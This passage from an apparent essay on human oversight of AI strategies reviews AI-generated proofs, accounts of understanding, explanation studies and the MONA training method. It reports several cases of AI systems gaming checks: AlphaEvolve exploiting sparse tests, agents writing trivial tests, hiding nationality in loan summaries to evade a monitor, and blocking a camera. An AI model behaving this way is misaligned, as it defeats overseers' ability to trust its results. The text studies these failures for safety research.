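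Explaining it is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft guide runs to 265 pages and reduces the result to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by a very high power but must also stay small, and the tension between these requirements leads to the bound. AI did much of the work on other expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and no independent person has fully reviewed them.

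Mathematicians disagree about what this is worth. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). He still defended Alpöge. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, and James Maynard of Oxford said that people really wanted to know why it was true. Someone who only wants to know whether the statement is true can rely on the check, but it gives them very few ideas to use elsewhere.

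The table puts the cases side by side.

| Discovery | Search | Specification | Check | Unexplained at first | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | Lists of products | Correct matrix multiplication with few products | Exact equations | Why the new lists need so few products | Flip searches beat the 5×5 record, then did so without AlphaTensor's method as a start |
| AlphaDev, 2023 | Short instruction sequences | Sorted output and low running time | Every order of the inputs; timings for speed | Little, once people read the routine | A plain routine ran faster in one test |
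| FunSearch, 2023 | Programs that build objects | A large set with no three points on a line | Every pair of points | Why the program's rule works | Readers found a symmetry and used it |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Programs, including search programs | 4×4 multiplication with few products | Exact equations | Why 48 is enough | Researchers derived a version without complex numbers |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Proofs | The formal statement | Lean | Much of the argument | Outsiders found that the written and Lean proofs differ |
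| October release, 2026 | Proofs for about 4,000 problems | Each problem's statement | Lean for about 42% of main results | Many of the manuscripts | Three withdrawn within a day, 14 others revised |
| Yang–Mills, October 2026 | Proofs | Existence of the theory | Lean, and physicists who compared the statement | Parts of a 1,147-page proof | Dispute over what the statement covers |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Proofs | The hypothesis and a generalization | Several independent kernels | Key steps, even to its author | Code cut by 99.6%; explanations unfinished |

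### Loopholes in the checks

Some of the searches scored well because their checks were weak. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited checks that, for example, tested a condition at a limited number of points instead of across the whole range. Suppose a function must stay positive between 0 and 1, and the check tests only 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at each of these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. A search that gains by letting the function go negative will tend to find something like this. The remedy is an exact check, or one that guarantees a limit on how much the function can change between the points.

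A formal proof has fewer such gaps, but the theorem's statement can contain one. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) warned that an AI might make a proof look believable by slipping in inconsistent variables before the theorem, which would then hold only because nothing meets its conditions. He said such tricks had been rare so far. A tool called Comparator is meant to catch them, though it was at best in beta when he wrote.

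Rute was also wary of extra axioms, which let a proof assume a published result without proving it in Lean, and thought each one made a proof twice as hard to trust. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann proof that rests on three declared axioms of this kind. An outside check confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly those three, but people still have to confirm that the axioms match the theorems they cite. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published their own Navier–Stokes proof on the same day as the Riemann proof, but according to its repository, a numerical certificate that the proof depends on had yet to be released.

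The checker can also have faults. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, and people have written versions of its kernel in several languages because two versions are unlikely to share a bug. For the Riemann proof, the Lean organizations also used checkers formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checkers on an inert export so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. An incorrect proof could then get through only if a bug affected all the checkers at once.

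### Trusting the result and trusting the searcher

In the October release, one model produced both results with Lean proofs and results without them. An overseer can accept the results with Lean proofs without knowing anything about the model, provided someone has read the statements. But she can't infer from those proofs that the other results are correct. Lean rejects failed attempts, so the proofs that pass would look equally good whether the model is usually right or usually wrong.

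To judge the unverified results, an overseer without a checker would need to know how often the model's proofs are wrong before any filtering. Sutherland asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. OpenAI did publish counts of the problems attempted and summaries of some of the model's reasoning. But a count of unsolved problems leaves out the proofs that looked finished but were wrong, which are the ones that matter to her. She would need experts to review a random sample of the unverified manuscripts. That would give her an error rate for mathematics, which may not hold for other work.

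Outside mathematics, there is often no equivalent of Lean. Software can't certify an unexplained answer in medicine or materials science, where people have to test it on patients or samples. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If the head of security learns that the model behind her network agent has proved a famous theorem, she has good reason to think it can find filter rules that no person would have found. But she can't tell from the theorem whether those rules are safe to install, and she has no equivalent of Lean to check them.

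## What counts as understanding a strategy, and how it has been tested

An overseer who can't check a strategy the way Lean checks a proof may try to understand it instead. Understanding can mean at least three things: being able to explain why the strategy works, to devise it or a similar one oneself, or to predict what it will lead to in new cases. Dai once used the word in a weaker sense, for seeing that an action is good without being able to say why. A plumber fixing a leaking tap may have all three abilities, but a person can have any one without the others. Each protects an overseer from a different danger.

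The philosopher Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) treats understanding as a set of such abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reason. She can also do this for similar cases where the reason is slightly different. A standard example of someone who lacks these abilities is a child whose father tells her that faulty wiring burned down their house. She knows why the house burned down, but she can't say whether a different fault would have started a fire. An overseer who can only repeat the agent's explanation is in the same position. Some philosophers reply that understanding why is just reliably knowing a correct explanation. Even if they are right, the overseer still needs a way to tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one, and the best way is to use the explanation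 to draw conclusions about similar cases.

### Explaining why a strategy works

An overseer can explain a strategy if she can say which of its parts produce the effect, by what steps, and under what conditions. In *Depth* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens finds the parts that matter by removing details from an account as long as the result still follows. If a cannonball breaks a window, the explanation doesn't need the ball's exact weight, because a slightly lighter ball would also have broken it. Strevens also requires an explanation to be correct, so on his view a false story gives no understanding, even if it is satisfying.

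His method suggests a test. Suppose the head of security thinks the four hundred filter rules work because sixty of them slow down the copying of the database until an alarm goes off. A colleague installs only those sixty on the test copy of the network and stages some thefts, then does the same with the other 340. If the alarms catch the thieves with the sixty rules installed but miss them with the 340, the head of security passes. If the 340 do just as well, her explanation is wrong or incomplete, even though the full set works.

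Someone can explain an event well without being able to predict or reproduce it. A geologist can explain an earthquake by showing that two blocks of rock stuck together along a fault, stress built up, and the blocks slipped. But she can't predict when the next earthquake will come or produce one herself.

The main safety benefit of an explanation is that it shows where a strategy will stop working. If the head of security understands that the rules work by delaying a thief until the alarm goes off, she knows to review them when someone raises the alarm's threshold, which she couldn't learn from a clean record.

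Mathematicians have long argued about how much of a proof anyone has to understand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and a computer confirmed that a smallest counterexample can't contain any of them. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko called a proof *surveyable* if a mathematician can go through all of it, and pointed out that nobody had gone through the computer's part. He concluded that the theorem rests partly on an experiment, because people have to rely on a report of what the computer did.

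Tymoczko compared this with an imaginary community that accepts a theorem because "Simon says" so. Simon is a genius who proved many results in the ordinary way before he stopped giving proofs. Tymoczko thought relying on Simon and relying on a computer have the same logical form, and that the difference is how much evidence people have that computers are reliable. An overseer who trusts an agent because its earlier proposals turned out well is in the same position as the community that trusts Simon.

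In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that the quarrel over the four-colour proof arose mostly because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result, rather than because they doubted the theorem. He had seen the effects of giving people results without understanding. Early in his career he proved theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, so fast that other mathematicians left the subject. His papers relied on background he hadn't explained, and students heard that he was cleaning the field out. Later he put more effort into teaching the ways of thinking behind his results, and more people were able to build on them.

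The four-colour proof also shows that someone can explain a strategy at one level and not at another. A mathematician can see why checking those arrangements is enough without checking any of them. Similarly, the head of security might understand the procedure that generated her rules, and why it can't produce a rule that routes traffic around a sensor, without reading the rules. She would then know that the alarm figures haven't been lowered by routing traffic around sensors, but she wouldn't know why the rules keep intruders out.

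### Devising a strategy like it

An overseer can reproduce a strategy if she can arrive at it, or at one that solves a similar problem, without the agent's help. A colleague could test the head of security by giving her a network with a different layout, having her write rules for it without the agent, and trying them out. Neil Robertson and colleagues would pass the equivalent test in mathematics, because in the 1990s they used Appel and Haken's approach to build a new proof of the four-colour theorem. The new proof used 633 arrangements and, like the original, had to be checked by computer.

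A person can also have this ability without the others. A good comedian may write new jokes for decades without being able to say why they are funny. She still has to try them out on small audiences, because she can't tell which ones will get a laugh.

A reviewer who can reproduce a proposal does not need to trust the proposer. If the head of security would have written the same rules herself, it matters much less why the agent proposed them or what it left out, because the rules no longer depend on its judgement. They may still contain her own mistakes, and they may contain the agent's too if she learned to write such rules by copying its examples.

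The best evidence that people can learn to reproduce an AI's strategies comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

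AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the list of values inside the network at step *t* of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the same list for a worse line. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

Among the lists that satisfy this, they took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. This list measures a quantity that is at least as high in the preferred line as in the alternative throughout. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They call each *v* a concept.

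They then discarded most of the concepts. To check whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. To find concepts that were new to people, they kept only those they could rebuild more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. That removed 27.1% of the rest.

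Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. The players first tried puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
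|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. The gains are whole numbers that add up to 11, and three are zero and two are negative, so the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors from zero, instead of about seven.

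The grandmasters also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues did have one for the AI student, which improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without one for the grandmasters, they can't rule out that the lesson only encouraged the players to look for strange moves. They accept this possibility, though they think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

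For one concept, a grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. In one of these puzzles, AlphaZero sends a bishop further forward than seems natural, so that Black pushes a pawn to chase it away. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, and a later queen sacrifice works only because of that weakness. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster could explain why provoking the pawn was clever.

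*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes another player, a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in the first round and explained its plan well. White was a pawn down but in no hurry, because Black had no active moves. But the player could not reproduce the plan in a new position that called for the same concept, and rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could use a rook to hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there. The players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

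Schut and colleagues had trouble explaining the concepts, and they admit that it may not be clear what the example positions for a concept have in common. So the grandmasters may have learned to reproduce something that nobody in the study could fully explain.

The study's results on what people can learn are encouraging, but it scored answers by whether they matched AlphaZero's own choice of move. That is reasonable in chess, where games show that AlphaZero's moves are good. If the teacher were an agent trying to mislead the head of security, a rising score would show only that she was learning to agree with it.

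### Predicting what a strategy will lead to

An overseer can predict a strategy's consequences if she forecasts them correctly in cases she hasn't seen. The head of security could write down what she expects the new rules to do when a branch office opens, when payroll runs, and when a thief uses a stolen laptop. Her team would then stage each case on the test copy. She passes if her forecasts are clearly more accurate than those of a colleague who knows only the rules' past record.

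Sailors could predict tides from the Moon for centuries before Newton explained them, and nobody can make a tide.

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the philosopher Henk de Regt gives a related ability a central place in science. He calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who finds the kinetic theory of gases intelligible can see that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. For de Regt, intelligibility depends on people's skills and doesn't require the theory to be true. Rules intelligible to this year's security team may therefore not be intelligible to its successors, and a false theory may give clear forecasts that hold until something unusual happens.

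Foresight-based endorsement depends on prediction because prediction lets an overseer catch bad consequences before they occur. If the head of security can foresee that the rules will stop the payroll run, she can reject them without knowing how they would stop it. But she may not notice when a new case is too different from the ones she has practised on, and an explanation can help her notice.

Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how AI models work, test a narrower ability called *simulatability*, which is how well someone can predict a model's output. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguish two forms in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and has to say how to change the input to get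 a different output.

Recent studies of language models usually ask people or other models to predict a model's answer to an altered question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. Its user should then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the user. When the output is a long text, no explanation can tell a user the exact wording, but it can narrow the possibilities. The head of security might be satisfied with an explanation that let her predict only that the agent's rules will never touch the sensors.

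These studies measure how much an explanation helps by collecting predictions before and after a predictor reads it. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), slightly simplified, a predictor *P* knows the original question *x*, the model's answer *y* and the altered question *x′*. It first predicts the model's answer to *x′* as *P(x, y, x′)*, then reads the explanation *e* and predicts again as *P(x, y, e, x′)*. The explanation is useful if the later predictions are more often right.

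Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The questions in each pair mostly differed in only one or two facts. Five other AI models predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which cut their error rate by 11% to 36.5%. For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% cuts the error rate by 30%. A model's own explanation helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

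But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An overseer who relied on the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would drive on again.

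People seem to gain less from explanations than AI predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but they call the improvement modest and uneven, and the sample was small. An overseer whose confidence rises this much while her accuracy barely changes will approve more actions without catching many more bad ones.

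Volunteers did best when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to change a right prediction to a wrong one. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would consider police officers' work dangerous. In the same study, strong AI judges improved by about 15 percentage points and weak ones by about 31. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge matched their predictions only about 60% of the time, so results from AI predictors may not carry over to a human overseer.

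Training models to explain themselves hasn't reliably helped. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which are harder to explain than choices between two answers about a patient. It used five AI predictors of very different strength. Before training, the explanations gave no benefit. After training, they helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong. A model can also give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice, so a single run isn't enough to determine whether an explanation is faithful, according to the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

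Even perfect simulatability would not be enough for foresight-based endorsement. If the head of security could predict every rule the agent will propose next month, she still wouldn't know whether those rules will keep intruders out. She would still know how the agent will behave in situations nobody has tested, which matters if she plans to let it act without asking her.

### Using the model only as a source of knowledge

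Hubinger also reviews *microscope AI*, a proposal in which people would make decisions themselves, using what they learn from a model, instead of having an AI agent act. Developers would train a model only to predict data. They would use transparency tools, which show what is happening inside a network, to make sure that the model isn't optimizing (searching for ways to achieve some goal). They would then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a network to a telescope, which is interesting mainly for what it shows about the stars.

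On the company network, developers would train a model to predict break-ins from ten years of logs. Researchers would look inside the model for patterns that come before break-ins, and the head of security would use those patterns to write new rules. She would never have to approve an action that an AI proposed, so no agent could earn her approval by disabling an alarm. But she would need the skill to devise strategies herself, and she would have to trust that the researchers' tools show what the model learned.

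Chess offers some support for the idea. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues also extracted concepts that seemed new and taught them to human players. However, AlphaZero wouldn't qualify as microscope AI because it searches for winning moves. Hubinger also doubts that prediction can be cleanly separated from optimization. A model that can identify which action would best serve a given goal probably has to do some optimizing to find it.

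Hubinger thinks better-informed people might be able to replace AI agents when there are only a few important decisions to make, such as how to run a company or direct research, because paying a person to make those costs little. It wouldn't work for large numbers of small decisions, where hiring people costs too much. He also notes that nobody knows how much effort it will take to extract what a model has learned. In the chess study, which gives some idea of the effort, four of the world's best players each worked through 36 to 48 difficult puzzles and afterwards found AlphaZero's move about half the time. The head of security could perhaps use microscope AI to rewrite her filter rules once a year, but not to respond to an attack that is over in seconds.

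## Training experiments: rewarding results, steps or foreseen consequences

Developers choose a standard of approval when they decide what to reward in training. They can reward an agent for a correct final result, for each step a judge finds sound, or for the good a judge expects an action to do. Researchers call rewards for final results *outcome supervision* and rewards for steps *process supervision*. Most comparisons of the two use mathematics, where a program can grade the answers and people can grade the steps.

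### Right answers and sound reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on primary-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of *correctly* answered problems in which human markers find at least one wrong step. For example, one model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" before correctly answering that a man uses 12 face masks in two days.

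One version of the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. Another was given five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the process. At test time each version again wrote 96 solutions, and the system picked one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. The reward model in this table was trained only on whether final answers were right.

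| What the training rewarded | How the system picked a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Right final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| High scores from the reward model | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

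Rewarding answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitation did, and it needed only one to four tokens (words or parts of words) of human labelling per question instead of hundreds. But more of the right answers came with faulty reasoning. The rates of faulty reasoning are uncertain, because markers checked 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. With majority voting among each model's answers, the rate was 7.9% for the answer-trained model and 4.8% for the imitation-trained model if both markers had to see a mistake, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough.

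The last row surprised Uesato and colleagues. The reward model was trained without marks for individual steps, yet its scores agreed with the human marks for steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely helps to reach the right answer. In other settings a bad step can help a great deal. For example, an agent can improve its alarm record by disabling the alarm.

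Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They paid people to mark 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4, then trained a reward model to predict the marks. They multiplied the predicted probabilities that each step was right to score a solution by the probability that all its steps were right. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of about 90%. If one drops to 20%, the score falls to about 18%.

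The step-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and beat a reward model trained on final answers. On 234 questions from recent American science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had learned from different data. The answer-trained model had about ten times as many solutions, while the people marking steps mostly saw solutions that were wrong but convincing. So Lightman and colleagues ran a second, smaller comparison in which every small reward model learned from the same solutions, with their large step-trained model standing in for the human markers. Training on step marks again gave better results. But Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers,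 so they didn't measure how often the reasoning was sound. They also never trained the solution-writing model against the reward model, so the experiment can't show whether a model would learn to write steps that only look right.

People who mark a model's steps need to understand the task, and in the 2022 study they also had a reference solution to consult. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a trainer can reward a chip layout for its power use and area without knowing how to design a chip, but marking each design decision takes an expert. Their rule of thumb is to reward outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and to reward steps otherwise.

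### Back to rewarding answers, and beyond it

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, which showed how much a model could learn from rewards for answers alone. The company trained a large language model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was shown no human-written reasoning. During training its score on a hard American high-school competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, and it began to write long chains of reasoning in which it went back and corrected itself.

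DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps and given up. Its developers reported that it was hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate one is right, and that training a model to judge steps invites reward hacking. But because R1-Zero's reward depended only on the answer and a simple format, its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. The developers added readable examples to the training of the final R1. Checking only the answer does not ensure that an overseer can understand the reasoning well enough to approve it.

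By November 2025 DeepSeek itself was arguing that answers were not enough. A proof has no final number to check, and a right number can follow from bad reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and a verifier that marks them, both of them language models. The training works roughly like this:

1. The verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a mark.
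2. A further check, which DeepSeek calls *meta-verification*, asks whether the listed problems are real. Without it, a verifier could give the right mark and invent the reasons.
3. The proof-writer earns reward for good proofs, and also for finding the faults in its own work and repairing them before it hands the proof in.
4. As the proofs get harder to mark, the developers spend more computation on each verification and use the results to train a better verifier, without human marks.

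The fourth step resembles iterated amplification and shares its weakness, since nothing outside the loop corrects an error that the proof-writer and every verifier miss. DeepSeek reports strong results in mathematical competitions and hopes to tackle research-level problems later.

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) uses language models to check whether each step of a solution follows from the problem and the steps already accepted. Lean checks every step of a formal proof with certainty, so rewarding a completed proof also rewards each of its steps. The difference between rewarding results and rewarding steps matters most where no such checker exists.

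Even with a perfect marker of steps, an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning still has an incentive to use early steps to set up later ones, because it also gets credit for what those early steps make possible. If its first step looks sound but quietly makes the last step easier to fake, it earns full marks for both.

### Two objectives

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed changing which rewards a step gets credit for. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Suppose an agent is in situation *sᵢ* and takes action *aᵢ*, which earns the reward *r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the action that maximizes

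*r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + E[γ *r*(*sᵢ₊₁*, *aᵢ₊₁*) + γ² *r*(*sᵢ₊₂*, *aᵢ₊₂*) + …],

where E is the average over what may happen next and γ, a number up to 1, says how much later rewards count. MONA trains it to maximize

*r*ᴵ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + *r*ᴬ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the step helps with the rest of the task. The sum includes no later rewards. The agent can still learn to plan well over the long term, but only because the overseer expects those plans to be good.

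The difference shows in a made-up case where the network agent first decides which sensors report to the alarm system, then changes the filter rules. Its reward for the second step depends on how few alarms follow.

| Plan | Reward for step 1 | Reward for step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every sensor, then write good rules | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Silence the noisiest sensors, then write any rules | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

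Ordinary reinforcement learning favours silencing the sensors because the total reward is higher. MONA trains the first step only on that step's scores, 0.6 for keeping the sensors and 0.4 for silencing them, so the agent learns to keep them and then writes the best rules it can. This works even if the head of security doesn't realise that silencing sensors would hide attacks, as long as she finds it slightly odd.

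Farquhar and colleagues call a plan like the second one *multi-step reward hacking*, meaning that it needs at least two steps together to get the high score. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, for instance by making a human rater think the action will turn out well. They regard this single-step hacking as an easier problem, because one step gives an agent less room to undermine the evaluation or reach situations nobody has seen before.

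### Three test environments

The experiments gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA exactly the same rewards, so only the crediting differed.

**Writing one's own tests.** An agent based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English. It first wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests together covered the problem. The agent then wrote the code and was rewarded according to the share of its own tests that the code passed. The prompt told the agent to be a bad programmer because the model already solved such problems so well that training could improve it little.

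Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, then code that always returned that answer. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on better, hidden tests. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but clearly higher on the hidden ones. It also tried easy tests during training, but it got no reward for the way they made the later coding step easier.

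**Judging loans.** The agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

Both agents learned to avoid the monitor's penalty almost entirely. The MONA agent made the right decision roughly 70% of the time, about as often as it could without nationality. The ordinary agent did much better because it had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. Given a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that the applicant had very little money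 to spare. Changing the nationality label sharply lowered the ordinary agent's scores but did not affect the MONA agent's. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think the model already avoided the subject before this training began.

**Blocking a camera.** In a small grid world, a simple program has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. By first pushing a box in front of the camera, a program can score with both boxes. MONA's program pushed in one box, while programs trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera. This is a toy version of Christiano's disabled alarm in which the researchers could vary how far ahead the program looked and how good the approval was.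 As approval got noisier, the program needed to look further ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it could look far enough ahead to do the task well without blocking the camera.

These results show that removing credit for later rewards can be enough to remove a hack. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues built all three environments so that the hack would appear and they could recognize it. They learned little from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but the agents never settled into colluding under either method.

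### What approval may depend on

MONA loses its protection if the overseer looks at results before approving. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as approval instead of asking a judge how good the summary was. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would use nationality without being told it.

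They list six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer asks whether the action would help if she finished the task herself | Rules out plans that she couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | She can misjudge it |
| The overseer relies on a prediction market or a research team | Forecasters may foresee a high score without saying that it comes from a hack |
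| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that basing approval on an overseer's prediction of an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they used that kind of approval in their main experiments. Approval is no longer based on foresight once somebody carries out the plan and looks at the score. Even without seeing the score, the overseer may not understand much of the plan. When a commenter on their post said that traders in a prediction market might foresee a good result without anyone grasping the plan, an author agreed that it would no longer be accurate to say individual humans understand the strategy.

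The ban on results has exceptions in practice. When asked about agents that use a computer, an author suggested letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, because that seemed safe and would prevent silly mistakes. The length of a step then determines how much of the outcome she sees. If a step covered a month of filter rules, she would be judging the trial log again.

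### The price, and whether anyone should pay it

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can make an agent perform worse. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move, the 37th of the second game, that experts first took for a blunder. MONA would probably never have produced that move, since no judge would have approved of it in advance. The method gives up "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". Christiano described the same loss when he argued against refusing everything an overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems much more capable than people. Writing in January 2025, they didn't recommend it for current systems, whose hacks they thought developers could still find and fix.

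They also prove a limit on how much performance the agent can lose. Suppose the approval for each action equals the score that an expert would expect to get by taking over after it. An agent that maximizes immediate reward plus this approval then does at least as well as the expert, because in each situation it picks the action that works best if she takes over next, which is never worse than the action she would have chosen. This partly answers Dai, who had asked what rewards could add to imitation. An agent trained by MONA can find actions that its overseer would recognize as good but would not have thought of. The proof assumes that the expert's estimates are accurate, and "at least as well" refers to the measured reward, which may be flawed.

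A commenter asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. An author replied that he didn't believe any lab was competent enough to have already found every improvement, and that the method usually lowers the reward that companies measure. Another commenter wanted tests on tasks that nobody had chosen for their loopholes. The authors wanted them too, but the core team had moved on to other work.

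### Doubts about MONA

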